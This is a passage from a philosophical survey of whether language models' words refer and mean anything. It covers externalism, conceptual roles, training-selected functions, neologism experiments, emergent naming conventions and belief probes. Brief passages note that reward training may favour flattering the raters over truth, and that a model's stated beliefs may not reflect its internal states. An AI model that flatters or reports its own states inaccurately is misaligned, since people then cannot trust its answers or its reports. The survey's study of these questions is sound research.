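Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that there is no fact about what "bat" means in a model's sentence "a bat is a mammal". Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, much as they might if ants left a trail that looked like writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can learn a lot by relying on it.

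Their first reason holds only for the model's input. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, only older programs kept a single vector for a word such as "bank" in every context. By the middle layers of a modern model, "bat" in a passage about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a passage about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. The second reason comes close to the redescription fallacy. The third shows that models can be unreliable, but an unreliable speaker can still use words with their usual meanings.

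Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the adjusted vector is also open to countless interpretations unless something connects it to bats. That is a fair reply, but it shifts the question from intentions to internal states. If the state that leads the model to write "bat" is about the animal, the model meets much of their own undemanding condition for intending to refer to it, but a state that isn't about anything can't be an intention about bats.

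Other philosophers have tried to show that reference doesn't require this intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that Kripke required it only to make sure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. On this argument, language models provide the same continuity for names and for natural kind terms such as "water", because engineers design them to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement altogether. She points out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that young children use names competently, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

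Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, even though the photocopier intends nothing, because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a language model composes sentences that nobody wrote before. But if "Paris", "capital" and "France" keep their references when a model reuses them, the way they combine can fix the meaning of a new sentence, as it does when a person says something new.

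Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English ones, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They use this to argue that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can agree and still hold that the two models' words refer to different things, because on this view what goes on inside a speaker doesn't determine reference by itself. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there use "water" to refer to that liquid, while people on Earth use it to refer to H<sub>2</sub>O, even if neither group knows any chemistry.

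Names with more than one bearer are harder for externalists to explain. Cappelen and Dever propose that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most of a model's training text about "Muhammad" concerned the boxer Muhammad Ali, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. "Paris" has the same problem, because it names cities in both France and Texas. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a historical chain explains how a word stays connected to things but not how a system selects the right one on a given occasion. He looks for reference in a wider pattern of use, which includes telling the two cities apart, accepting corrections and keeping to the same city as a conversation continues. Models can do much of this, though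 Rhee thinks any reference they have derives from human practice.

The externalist argument mainly supports the conclusion that the text has meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately leave open whether a model itself refers to anything when it produces a word that does. (Names that a model invents have no earlier history to inherit, so they need a separate explanation.)

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a counterpart to the octopus named Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say he can refer to Peano, even though his evidence is as limited as the octopus's. Unlike the octopus, Izzy is human and obviously wants to communicate. The octopus may therefore seem to mean nothing by "coconut" because readers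 doubt its intentions, rather than because it has never seen a coconut.

### Meaning as a place in a network

In a 2022 paper, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill questioned how much reference matters. As Millière and Buckner report, they pointed out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although the first has no clear referent and the second has none. On their account, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Someone who understands "capital" knows that a capital is a city and usually the seat of government. Text is good evidence of these relations because its writers were using the concepts.

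Relations between words partly match relations between things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which researchers estimated the coordinates of cities from language models' representations of the cities' names. The estimates were better than chance, and those from larger models were more accurate. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use to display them, and it did well at producing codes for other colour words. They also gave it grids made of text characters, with a few examples of what words such as "left" and "north" meant there. It could apply related words that weren't in the examples, even when the researchers had rotated the directions.

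The last result also illustrates a weakness of the account. Rotating a set of directions doesn't change the relations among them, so those relations can't determine which way is north. In the experiment, the examples supplied that information. More generally, any pattern of relations can fit many different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this point about "and". Anyone who uses the word correctly will accept "A and B" exactly when they accept both A and B. An electronic circuit can have the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, but it needn't mean "and". They argue that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if A and B already mean something.

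*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. A person can check the sentence against the world, but a model can compare it only with other things people say.

Like a text-only model, most people outside France learned about Paris from what somebody said or wrote, and what they learned was still about Paris. But they already had other words that they had learned by dealing with towns and governments, and the model has no words learned that way. Ned Block's version of conceptual role theory included these dealings, since it held that a concept's role connects what a thinker perceives with what it does. Piantadosi and Hill's account may explain much of what "and" and "justice" mean in a model's text, but to explain why "Paris" refers to one particular city,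 it must also appeal to something outside the network, such as the history of the word.

### Training that selects for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for this outside help in training. They argue that it can give some of a language model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, much as natural selection gave the frog's fly detector its function. For the capital of France, the argument goes like this:

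1. People who dealt with Paris and France wrote about them, so the training text carries information about both, and states that a model develops from the text can carry it too.
2. Predicting text does not by itself favour true sentences. A good predictor should continue a schoolchild's muddled homework with the wrong capital.
3. Developers then train the model further to give accurate answers. This favours internal states that lead it to write "Paris" and not "Lyon".
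4. Those states have the function of carrying information about which city is the capital. They malfunction when they lead the model to the wrong answer.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in closed domains such as board games. The final version of the paper, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2026), concludes that language models can have internal states about the world without images or a body.

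A critic might doubt that the third step selects for truth. Raters reward answers they think are accurate, so if they shared a mistake, training would favour states that reproduced it. This suggests that the states have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. But a frog's ancestors also caught flies only by responding to small dark shapes, and it is still natural to say that the frog's detector is for flies. Similarly, when raters know the capital of France, the fact that it is Paris helps to explain why they rewarded "Paris". The argument that training selects for truth is weaker for subjects on which raters are often wrong or prefer flattery, and stronger when the reward depends on whether a computer program runs correctly.

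Wojciech Kryszak raises another criticism in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post about the paper. He points out that engineers also adjust ordinary industrial controllers until they work well, and asks what makes a language model different. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the difference may be mostly one of degree. A controller's states could be about the temperature of a boiler in the same minimal way that a thermostat's states are about the temperature of a room. They can accept this because they claim only that some of a language model's states are about the world, and say that this doesn't require a mind or any understanding of language.

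Grindrod doubts that language models have the kind of aboutness that minds have, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that their words are meaningless. He argues that a theory of linguistic meaning should take into account that each use of a word depends on a language that already exists. He considers two such theories. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between people who know the bearer of a name and sustain the practice of using it, and people who just rely on them. A model could use names in the second way even if it could never use them in the first. Ruth Millikan held that words have functions much as hearts do. People keep reproducing the word "Paris" because it helps speakers and hearers coordinate about the city, and each new use gets its function from the earlier ones it copies. If a model's "Paris" belongs to this line of copies, it refers to the city whatever the model's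 internal states are like.

### The teacher, the parrot and the model

The theories agree about the teacher, though they give different reasons. They disagree more about the parrot and the language model.

| What gives the sentence or state its meaning | Teacher | Parrot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | She intends to talk about the city, so her words refer to it | The sounds have no meaning | The text has no meaning, though readers give it one |
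| A chain of use within a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Her word refers, even if she knows almost nothing about Paris | The sound doesn't refer unless the parrot belongs to the community | The word refers if the model belongs to the community |
| A chain of repetition (Pepp) | Her word refers | The sound may refer too | The word refers |
| Relations between concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | She draws the right conclusions from the sentence | The parrot draws no conclusions from it | The text has meaning so far as the model has learned the right relations |
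| Functions of internal states (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Her thought is about Paris | It may have states about food or its owner, but probably none about Paris | Some states are about Paris if training selected them for accuracy |
| Functions of words (Millikan, as Grindrod applies her) | Her word has the function that earlier uses gave it | The parrot is only mimicking the sentence | The word has its usual function |

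If merely repeating words passes on their reference, it is hard to deny that a parrot's words refer. This has some plausibility, since a parrot that has overheard "the key is under the mat" could reveal where the key is by repeating the sentence, although nobody would say that the parrot had told anyone. Grindrod treats a trained parrot as a mimic, so he needs a relevant difference between it and a language model. One candidate is that a model produces sentences that fit the context. If asked for Australia's capital, a model will write "Canberra", while a parrot taught a sentence about Paris will repeat that sentence.

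None of this shows that a model means something by the sentence. Fenoglio (2026) thinks in *Asymmetric Communication* that greater capability would never be enough to show it. In his view, meaning arises on the human side of the exchange because people decide whether a model's output is correct and are responsible for relying on it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a different standing.

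In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it, which normally requires both. They reject the objection that ChatGPT is just a text predictor by comparing it to a hundred-dollar bill, which is also just woven cotton and linen but is still worth a hundred dollars.

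They are right that describing the mechanism doesn't refute the observation. But "answers" can be used in a weak sense. A pocket calculator answers when someone types 7 + 5, and nobody concludes that it intends to inform them. Whether a model answers in the fuller sense depends on whether any of its states work as beliefs and intentions, and the observation can't settle that for someone who doubts it.

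### Senses, tools and robot bodies

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the common view that a text-only model can't think about anything because it has no senses. His argument goes back at least to the eleventh century, when the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man floating in the air who perceives nothing, not even his own limbs, yet is aware that he exists. Chalmers imagines a being that has never had senses or mental imagery. It might still judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be that all concepts are made of sensory material, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

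Anyone who distrusts inferences from what is conceivable will find this argument inconclusive. Chalmers thinks that a human born without senses would very probably never develop thought. But his opponents need the stronger claim that nothing could think without senses, and they have given little support for it.

A being with no connection to the world could not think about Barack Obama in particular, but Chalmers argues that language can provide that connection. If the being could receive and produce sentences, it could pick up the name "Obama" from other speakers, much as people do from newspapers. It would have only a partial grasp of "red", like someone who has read everything about colours in a black-and-white room. Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they don't think, but he doesn't argue that they do.

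Giving a model images may not be enough for it to refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect "dog" with barking and wagging tails, and would have far more information about the world than a text model. But like a text model, it would learn only from data that people had gathered through their own dealings with dogs. Unless its training selected internal states for tracking dogs, those states might represent only patterns in the recordings.

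Robots raise the same issue. If engineers attach a language model to a robot and use it only to translate instructions into commands, the robot's movements don't give the model's states any new connection to the world. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train them on images, language, joint positions and movements together. Some internal states then persist because they help the robot bring about the right result. Searle could still say that the man in the room receives only symbols from the robot's camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that the symbols are about a cup because of why the system came to use them as it does, whether or not anyone in the room understands them. Such training does more to connect a system to cups than to Paris, because a robot arm in a laboratory has no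 more contact with Paris than a text-only model has.

Tools make it harder to say what the system is, because a model may search the web, keep notes in a file and run programs it has written. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states about the world belong to the model, to another component, or to the whole arrangement while it is running. They also warn that a model's states may not match human concepts, even though people wrote the text it learned from. Training favours distinctions that help with prediction and reward, and nobody may have a word for some of them.

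## Giving symbols new meanings

A person who notices something that has no name can make up a word for it, as biologists did with "gene" and somebody did more recently with "doomscrolling". People also give old words new uses, as with the computer "mouse". So besides combining words and using them to refer to things, language users settle among themselves what the words will mean.

### Icons, indices and symbols

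The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by what connects them to the things they stand for. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait resembles the sitter. An index is physically or temporally connected to its object, as smoke is to fire. A symbol, such as a national flag, stands for its object only because the people who use it agree that it does.

A symbol's meaning depends only on agreement, so the people who made the agreement can replace it with a different one. Agreement can't, by contrast, make smoke a sign of rain or make a portrait look like someone else. People usually have to change a symbol's meaning together. A man who privately decides that "Tuesday" means Wednesday will miss his Tuesday appointments, because everyone else still uses the word in the old way.

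*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) describes how people give words new meanings on a small scale. In a common experiment, one person has to tell another which of several abstract shapes she means. The pair soon settle on a short name, such as "happy dog". They keep using it even when a vaguer description would do, but they don't assume that a new partner will understand it. If the purpose of the task changes, they drop the name for a better one without discussing it.

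Newell and Simon defined a symbol by what it lets a system do. By their definition, the markers for roles that researchers found inside Llama may well count as symbols. For Peirce, a symbol stands for something because its interpreters follow a convention, and nobody ever agreed on what those markers stand for. To find out whether a model uses symbols in Peirce's sense, researchers have to study how it treats conventions it shares with others.

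### Six traits of symbol use

Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, started from Peirce's account and described six traits of the way people use symbols:

- Receptive: people can take up an existing convention, for example by learning a word from a definition.
- Constructive: they can form a new convention, such as a short term for a situation that keeps coming up.
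- Embedded: they treat each symbol as part of a larger system, so a new symbol can change how they understand the old ones.
- Malleable: they can deliberately change what a symbol means. Mathematicians did this when they extended "number" to cover complex numbers.
- Meaningful: they use what symbols mean to guide their reasoning, and can explain why a step is justified.
- Graded: they have all these abilities to a greater or lesser degree. A young child may learn words easily but be unable to coin useful ones.

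Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind judged that the language models of 2021 were mostly receptive. Models could sometimes find a concept that united very different things, such as strings for particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, but only when asked. New training data could change how a model used a word, but researchers chose the data. Santoro and colleagues saw no sign that a model would change a word's meaning for a purpose of its own.

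They suggested three kinds of behaviour that would be stronger evidence of the constructive trait:

1. A model invents a term to make its explanation of an answer clearer.
2. Agents on a team invent terms so that they can communicate without revealing their strategy to opponents.
3. A model creates a mathematical concept in order to prove something new.

### Learning a new word

By 2020, language models could use an invented verb. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went outside to eat ice cream. The spelling is odd, but GPT-3 put the verb in the past tense and gave it a suitable subject.

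A model might write a plausible sentence with a new word and still be unable to reason with it. Julian Eisenschlos and colleagues tested this in *WinoDict* (2023), using puzzles like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", where the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. They replaced the crucial word (here, "large") with an invented one and supplied its definition. The models of the time did far worse on puzzles with these newly defined words than on the originals with ordinary words.

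Real new words make a harder test, because people rarely define them. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words in *KoAGE* and tested 21 models on them. Many are hard to work out from their form. For example, *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three longer words. For each model, the researchers separated the words that appeared before the end of its training data from those that appeared later.

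On the later words, the thirteen commercial models gave a correct definition 11 per cent of the time when they saw only the word, and 31 per cent after reading one sentence that used it. When they had to choose which of four expressions belonged in a blank, they were right 83 per cent of the time. Choosing correctly is weaker evidence of understanding than giving a definition, because a model can often succeed by ruling out the other three expressions. Even on words they had failed to define, models in the study chose correctly about 86 per cent of the time.

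The people in the shape-naming game remember "happy dog" the next time they meet, but a model normally needs a record of a new word to use it after the conversation ends.

### Old things with new names, and old words with new meanings

Models adopt a new convention less readily when it competes with an old one. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by giving them invented names for things in pictures and checking whether they kept using those names. The models used an invented name most for unfamiliar objects and least for objects that already had an ordinary name. Children are similarly reluctant to accept a second name for something they can already name. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented names most, while GPT-4o Mini favored the ordinary ones especially strongly.

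Giving a familiar word a new meaning creates the opposite problem, and the evidence on it is mixed. Ian McKenzie and colleagues included a test of this in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In a typical question, they told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π. The answer is 4, but larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the usual value better.

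In the same year, Jerry Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They showed models film reviews and similar texts with the labels swapped, so that "negative" marked the favourable ones. Small models kept using the labels in their normal senses, whereas large ones followed the swapped labels. One difference is that Wei's models saw examples of the changed usage, while McKenzie's received an instruction. GPT-3 had also seen examples when it correctly applied "left" and "north" in a grid whose directions researchers had rotated.

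Kim and colleagues found a related problem in newer models. They asked the models how each Korean word had been formed, for instance by blending two words or shortening a phrase, and then asked again with the word's definition supplied. The definition raised the commercial models' average score by 10.8 percentage points on words from after their training data ended, but by only 3.3 points on older words. With definitions, these models scored slightly higher on the unfamiliar words (59.3 per cent) than on the familiar ones (57.2 per cent). Kim and colleagues concluded that a model's prior analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct.

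This finding is about how words were formed rather than what they mean. The study excluded old words that had acquired new senses, so it doesn't show that models keep using old meanings. The models also differed in how the definition affected their scores. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on older words by nearly ten points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with the definition than without it.

In all these experiments, someone else changed the convention and the model had to follow it. For Santoro and colleagues, this would mainly show that the model is receptive. A malleable symbol user would sometimes notice that a word was causing confusion and propose a better meaning for it.

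### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put new words into a model directly. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. To the lists of numbers that Gemma already had for existing words, they added one for a new word (call it ~brief), and trained it as follows:

1. They took ordinary questions and added the request "Give me a ~brief answer."
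2. They paired each question with a suitable reply, in this case a single sentence.
3. They adjusted the numbers for ~brief until the request made such replies likely, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The model received only an unfamiliar token, with no definition and no resemblance to the English word "brief". Hewitt and colleagues trained other words for long answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. On average, these words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its normal replies to those in the training examples.

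They then asked the model what the new words meant. Gemma wrote that the word for wrong answers referred to answers that are "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". Nobody had trained it on descriptions of the word. Since a model can make up a convincing definition, Hewitt and colleagues tested Gemma's descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the new word. An accurate description should have had the same effect as the word. Longer descriptions, which another model had condensed from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, achieved 83 per cent of the intended change on average.

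One-word synonyms worked much less well, but one of them was surprising. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't.

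Some of the other synonyms may reflect the method more than what the model learned. The researchers had to start each new word from the numbers for an existing one, either "accurate" or "single", and these synonyms look like traces of the starting word. For the word that produced short answers, which started from "accurate", Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, which started from "single", it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The longer descriptions are better evidence that the model could report what a word did, though the one for the "like" word produced only 32 per cent of the intended change.

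Hewitt and colleagues also prevented Gemma from writing the new words, though it could respond to them and describe them. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, removed this restriction in a similar experiment with the model Mistral 7B. They used one new word to request answers suitable for children. Asking for a "not" or "anti-" version of the word produced more technical answers, so the model had connected the word to the rest of English to some extent.

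When asked what such answers were like, Mistral sometimes used words of its own, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It explained "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to write the word they had added and got confused, because it had never seen that word in a reply. So although these words look like the behaviour in Santoro and colleagues' first test, inventing a term to explain an answer, the model may not have invented them deliberately. "Mutexpoitary" doesn't make the explanation clearer, as a deliberately invented word should.

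### Coining words

In one of two tests of how models coin words, Kim and colleagues gave one model at a time the parts from which Koreans had built a new word and asked it to combine them. The models rarely produced exactly the same word, but in 82 per cent of cases they formed theirs by the same method, such as blending or compounding.

The other task was closer to how people coin words. Kim and colleagues reconstructed 25 situations in which a real Korean word had arisen. They gave four copies of a model different characters to play and had them talk to each other over twelve episodes, without telling them to invent a word. Afterwards, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name for the situation had emerged, and counted a success if at least two gave the same one.

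Success rates rose steeply from older models to newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021, never produced a shared name. GPT-4o did so in 20 per cent of sessions, GPT-5 in 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in all. Success rates for the commercial models of 2025 and 2026 ranged from 65 to 100 per cent, while smaller open models showed no clear trend.

These figures depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues tried three models with less help, and when the copies just conversed, they agreed on a new word in 8 to 24 per cent of sessions. Adding characters and a realistic social setting raised this to between 38 and 84 per cent. Adding a sentence that listed the ways Korean forms words raised it to between 88 and 94 per cent. That sentence didn't tell the models to coin anything, but it was a strong hint, and it also affected the words they made. When it mentioned only shortening,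 44 per cent of the new words were abbreviations, compared with 32 per cent under the neutral wording and 18 per cent of the words Koreans coined in the same situations.

In nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions, the group arrived at the real Korean word. Kim and colleagues used only words that a model had been unable to define on its own, but a model may partly recall a word it can't define, so some of these successes could come from memory. The results still show that recent models can coin and share a word when the situation encourages it, which is more than Santoro and colleagues saw in 2021.

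### Agreeing on names in groups

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied how a convention spreads when no one is in charge. They repeatedly paired copies of a model at random. Each member of a pair chose a "name" from a fixed list, and both earned points if they chose the same one. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to use a single name. Groups sometimes favoured particular names even though a single copy showed no preference at first. A large enough minority that stuck to a different name could make everyone else switch.

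This resembles the way human conventions form and change, and it shows that a group of models can keep to a convention that no researcher chose for it. But the names didn't refer to anything, and the copies only had to match each other, as drivers do when they all keep to the left.

In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues studied artificial words that did stand for something. One player used a word to describe an item, and the other had to pick out the item. Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs all developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The model pairs' vocabularies differed slightly from the human pairs', and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to the human ones.

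Santoro and colleagues' second test requires more strategic behavior. Their imagined agents invent terms to hide their plans from an opponent. The models in these experiments had no opponent, and the researchers set up the need for a shared word. A stronger test would be to give a team some other goal and see whether its members invent terms because doing so helps them reach it.

### New concepts in mathematics

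By 2021 some programs could build concepts in narrow fields. Kevin Ellis and colleagues' DreamCoder, for example, solved small programming problems and saved useful routines for later. It combined simpler routines it had made into one that finds the *n*th largest number in a list, and then used that routine to sort lists. Santoro and colleagues accepted that programs could construct such abstractions, but only in very simplified domains.

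A machine can also introduce a new object to prove something. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, combines a language model with a program that draws logical consequences. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the language model proposed adding the midpoint of the third side, labelled D, and the proof then followed easily. But D is a name for one point, and people already had the concept of a midpoint.

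Language models have since proved much harder theorems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. But a new proof may not contain new concepts, because a mathematician can prove a new theorem by combining old ideas in an unexpected way. Definitions in a machine's proof aren't enough to show that it contains new concepts either. Long computer-checked proofs usually contain many definitions, since naming a complicated expression once is easier than repeating it, and most of these definitions are abbreviations that nobody will need again.

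Asking whether a proof would still work without a new term doesn't separate abbreviations from real concepts, because mathematicians could in principle replace even "prime number" with its definition wherever it occurs. The term "prime" is valuable because it helps people see why theorems are true and find others. A machine's definition would pass Santoro and colleagues' third test if it did the same, at least for the proof it came from. A computer that checks each step can't judge that, so someone has to read the proof for its ideas. The theorems models have proved so far are excellent evidence that they can do mathematics, but only indirect evidence that they create concepts.

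### Can new sentences inherit their meaning?

A word that a model coins also raises a problem about reference. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. On this view, the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in its text must derive from people.

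Even if a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rejected the comparison between language models and photocopiers because language models also write new sentences.

Lederman and Mahowald reply by considering much simpler programs. One picks words at random from human texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the order of the words is an accident. They judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, just as it would if wind had blown sand into the shape of those words.

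A different program swaps one name for another in a sentence that somebody wrote. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because the name comes from earlier uses of "Plato" and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

A language model's new sentences could inherit their meaning in a similar way. The words get their meaning from the training text, but Lederman and Mahowald propose that the sentence must also be intelligible, meaning that somebody could understand it by following the conventions of English. Grammar isn't enough, because a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. As a rough test, they imagine training the model on gibberish. It would then produce gibberish, which suggests that its normal output is intelligible because the human text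 was.

### A name with no earlier use

This explanation fails for names the model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for them and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but GPT-4 can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses.

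Their stronger example is a picture that a model draws with keyboard characters. Suppose it draws a castle, calls the left-hand tower "Brindle" and writes that Brindle has two windows. Nobody could have referred to this tower before, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch defends his view that engineers built models to continue existing naming practices. That may explain how a model can use "Paris" to refer to the city, but there was no existing practice of calling this tower "Brindle" for the model to continue.

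Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could give the new name its reference at some other point:

- People who rate a model's answers might align its words with their own. But a model without this training could probably name the tower too, and its text would have as good a claim to mean something.
- The model's creators might intend its words to mean what they mean in English. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of because its maker intended the numbers to work that way. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could name a tower.
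- The user might intend the name to refer to whatever the model describes. But if a program that generates random prompts happened to produce the same request, the model would give the same answer, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer.

They think the most promising option for bibliotechnism is a fourth one, that readers supply the reference. Cappelen and Dever have developed a theory of this kind. The simplest version says that text means whatever readers would take it to mean, but then the sentence the wind made in the sand would mean the same as if a Shakespeare enthusiast had written it. Cappelen and Dever avoid this by choosing the interpretation that gives readers the most knowledge, since nobody can learn Shakespeare's date of birth from marks made by the wind.

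Lederman and Mahowald object to theories that base a text's meaning on its readers. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it isn't a word of English. They don't claim to have refuted all theories based on readers, but they think such a theory still has to explain why a model's text has meaning and the frog's croak doesn't.

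### Intentions, or something simpler

If the model has intentions, "Brindle" is no longer a puzzle, because a standard theory holds that a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, and the model could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can accept this without finding an intention inside the network or supposing that the model is conscious. They only have to show that attributing beliefs and intentions to the model explains its behaviour well, which means that the explanation predicts accurately, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use.

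For example, if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model will probably write that Lu does research, teaches and reads French. Although the model's weights and training data fully explain this answer, nobody could use them to predict it. Supposing that the model believes what the user said makes the answer easy to predict. Similarly, an observer who supposes that the model intends "Brindle" to name the left-hand tower can predict which tower the model will make taller if a user asks for a taller Brindle. If the model enlarged the gate instead, or used the name for different parts of the castle from one reply to the next, this supposition would predict its behavior poorly.

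Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. Their argument depends on the judgement that "Brindle" really refers to the tower. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead start from the claim that the model has no intentions and conclude that the name refers to nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a middle position, on which most of a model's text inherits its meaning but its new names have none. The drawback is that a perfectly clear description of the castle would then be partly meaningless.

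Millière and Buckner report Pepp's suggestion for explaining new names without full beliefs and intentions. A model might have a more basic ability, prior to language, to have a particular thing in mind, and it might get this ability from processing what it reads and writes. An infant who follows a toy with her eyes seems to have the toy in mind before she can name it or form a complicated intention about it. In a model, researchers could look for an internal state that tracks the left-hand tower through the conversation and links the name to it. Feng and Steinhardt's markers similarly link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand. But Pepp's proposal also needs to explain what makes such a state about the tower.

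In a talk for Umeå University's *#frAIday* (2024), Pepp said that words can get meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them, or from the language itself. She argued that human language involves both, whereas a model's text has only the meaning that comes from the language. This suggests another reply for bibliotechnists. English has a conventional way to introduce names, as in "Let's call the left-hand tower Brindle". If that sentence can inherit its meaning like any other, perhaps the convention itself attaches the name to the tower. Bibliotechnists would then have to explain how a sentence can introduce a name when nobody intends it to, which most theories of naming don't allow.

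The model pairs in Kouwenhoven's experiment make it harder to argue that only human readers give words their reference. One model sends an artificial word and the other picks the right item, without a person needing to read the exchange as it happens. Someone who holds this view could say that the word refers to nothing until a researcher looks at the record. Or they could count the receiving model as a reader, but then they would have to explain why the model can take a word to stand for something when a thermostat receiving a signal can't.

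## Whether language models have states that work as beliefs

Whether "Brindle" names a tower depends partly on whether the model intends it to, and we can't find that out by asking the model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model can answer a question about its beliefs by producing the sort of answer its training favoured, without using any record of those beliefs. Asking in a cleverer way doesn't help much, because the model also responds to the wording of the question.

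People also say things they don't believe, but their actions often reveal this. Suppose a woman says there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, then turns down a bet that pays her two pounds if it rains and costs her one pound if it doesn't. If she believed what she said, she would expect to gain 80 pence on average. Unless she dislikes betting, her refusal is a reason to doubt that she does. A language model can likewise state a probability and then make choices that don't reflect it. So researchers have looked for evidence of belief in the model's internal activity and in how consistent its choices are.

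### Reading "true" and "false" from a network

A probe for belief is a small program that tries to tell, from a model's internal activity alone, whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They collect simple sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. They give each sentence to the model and record the activity at its last word in one of the later layers. By then the activity can carry information about the whole sentence.
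3. They adjust the probe until it gives high scores to activity from true sentences and low scores to activity from false ones.
4. They test it on new sentences, preferably about a different subject.

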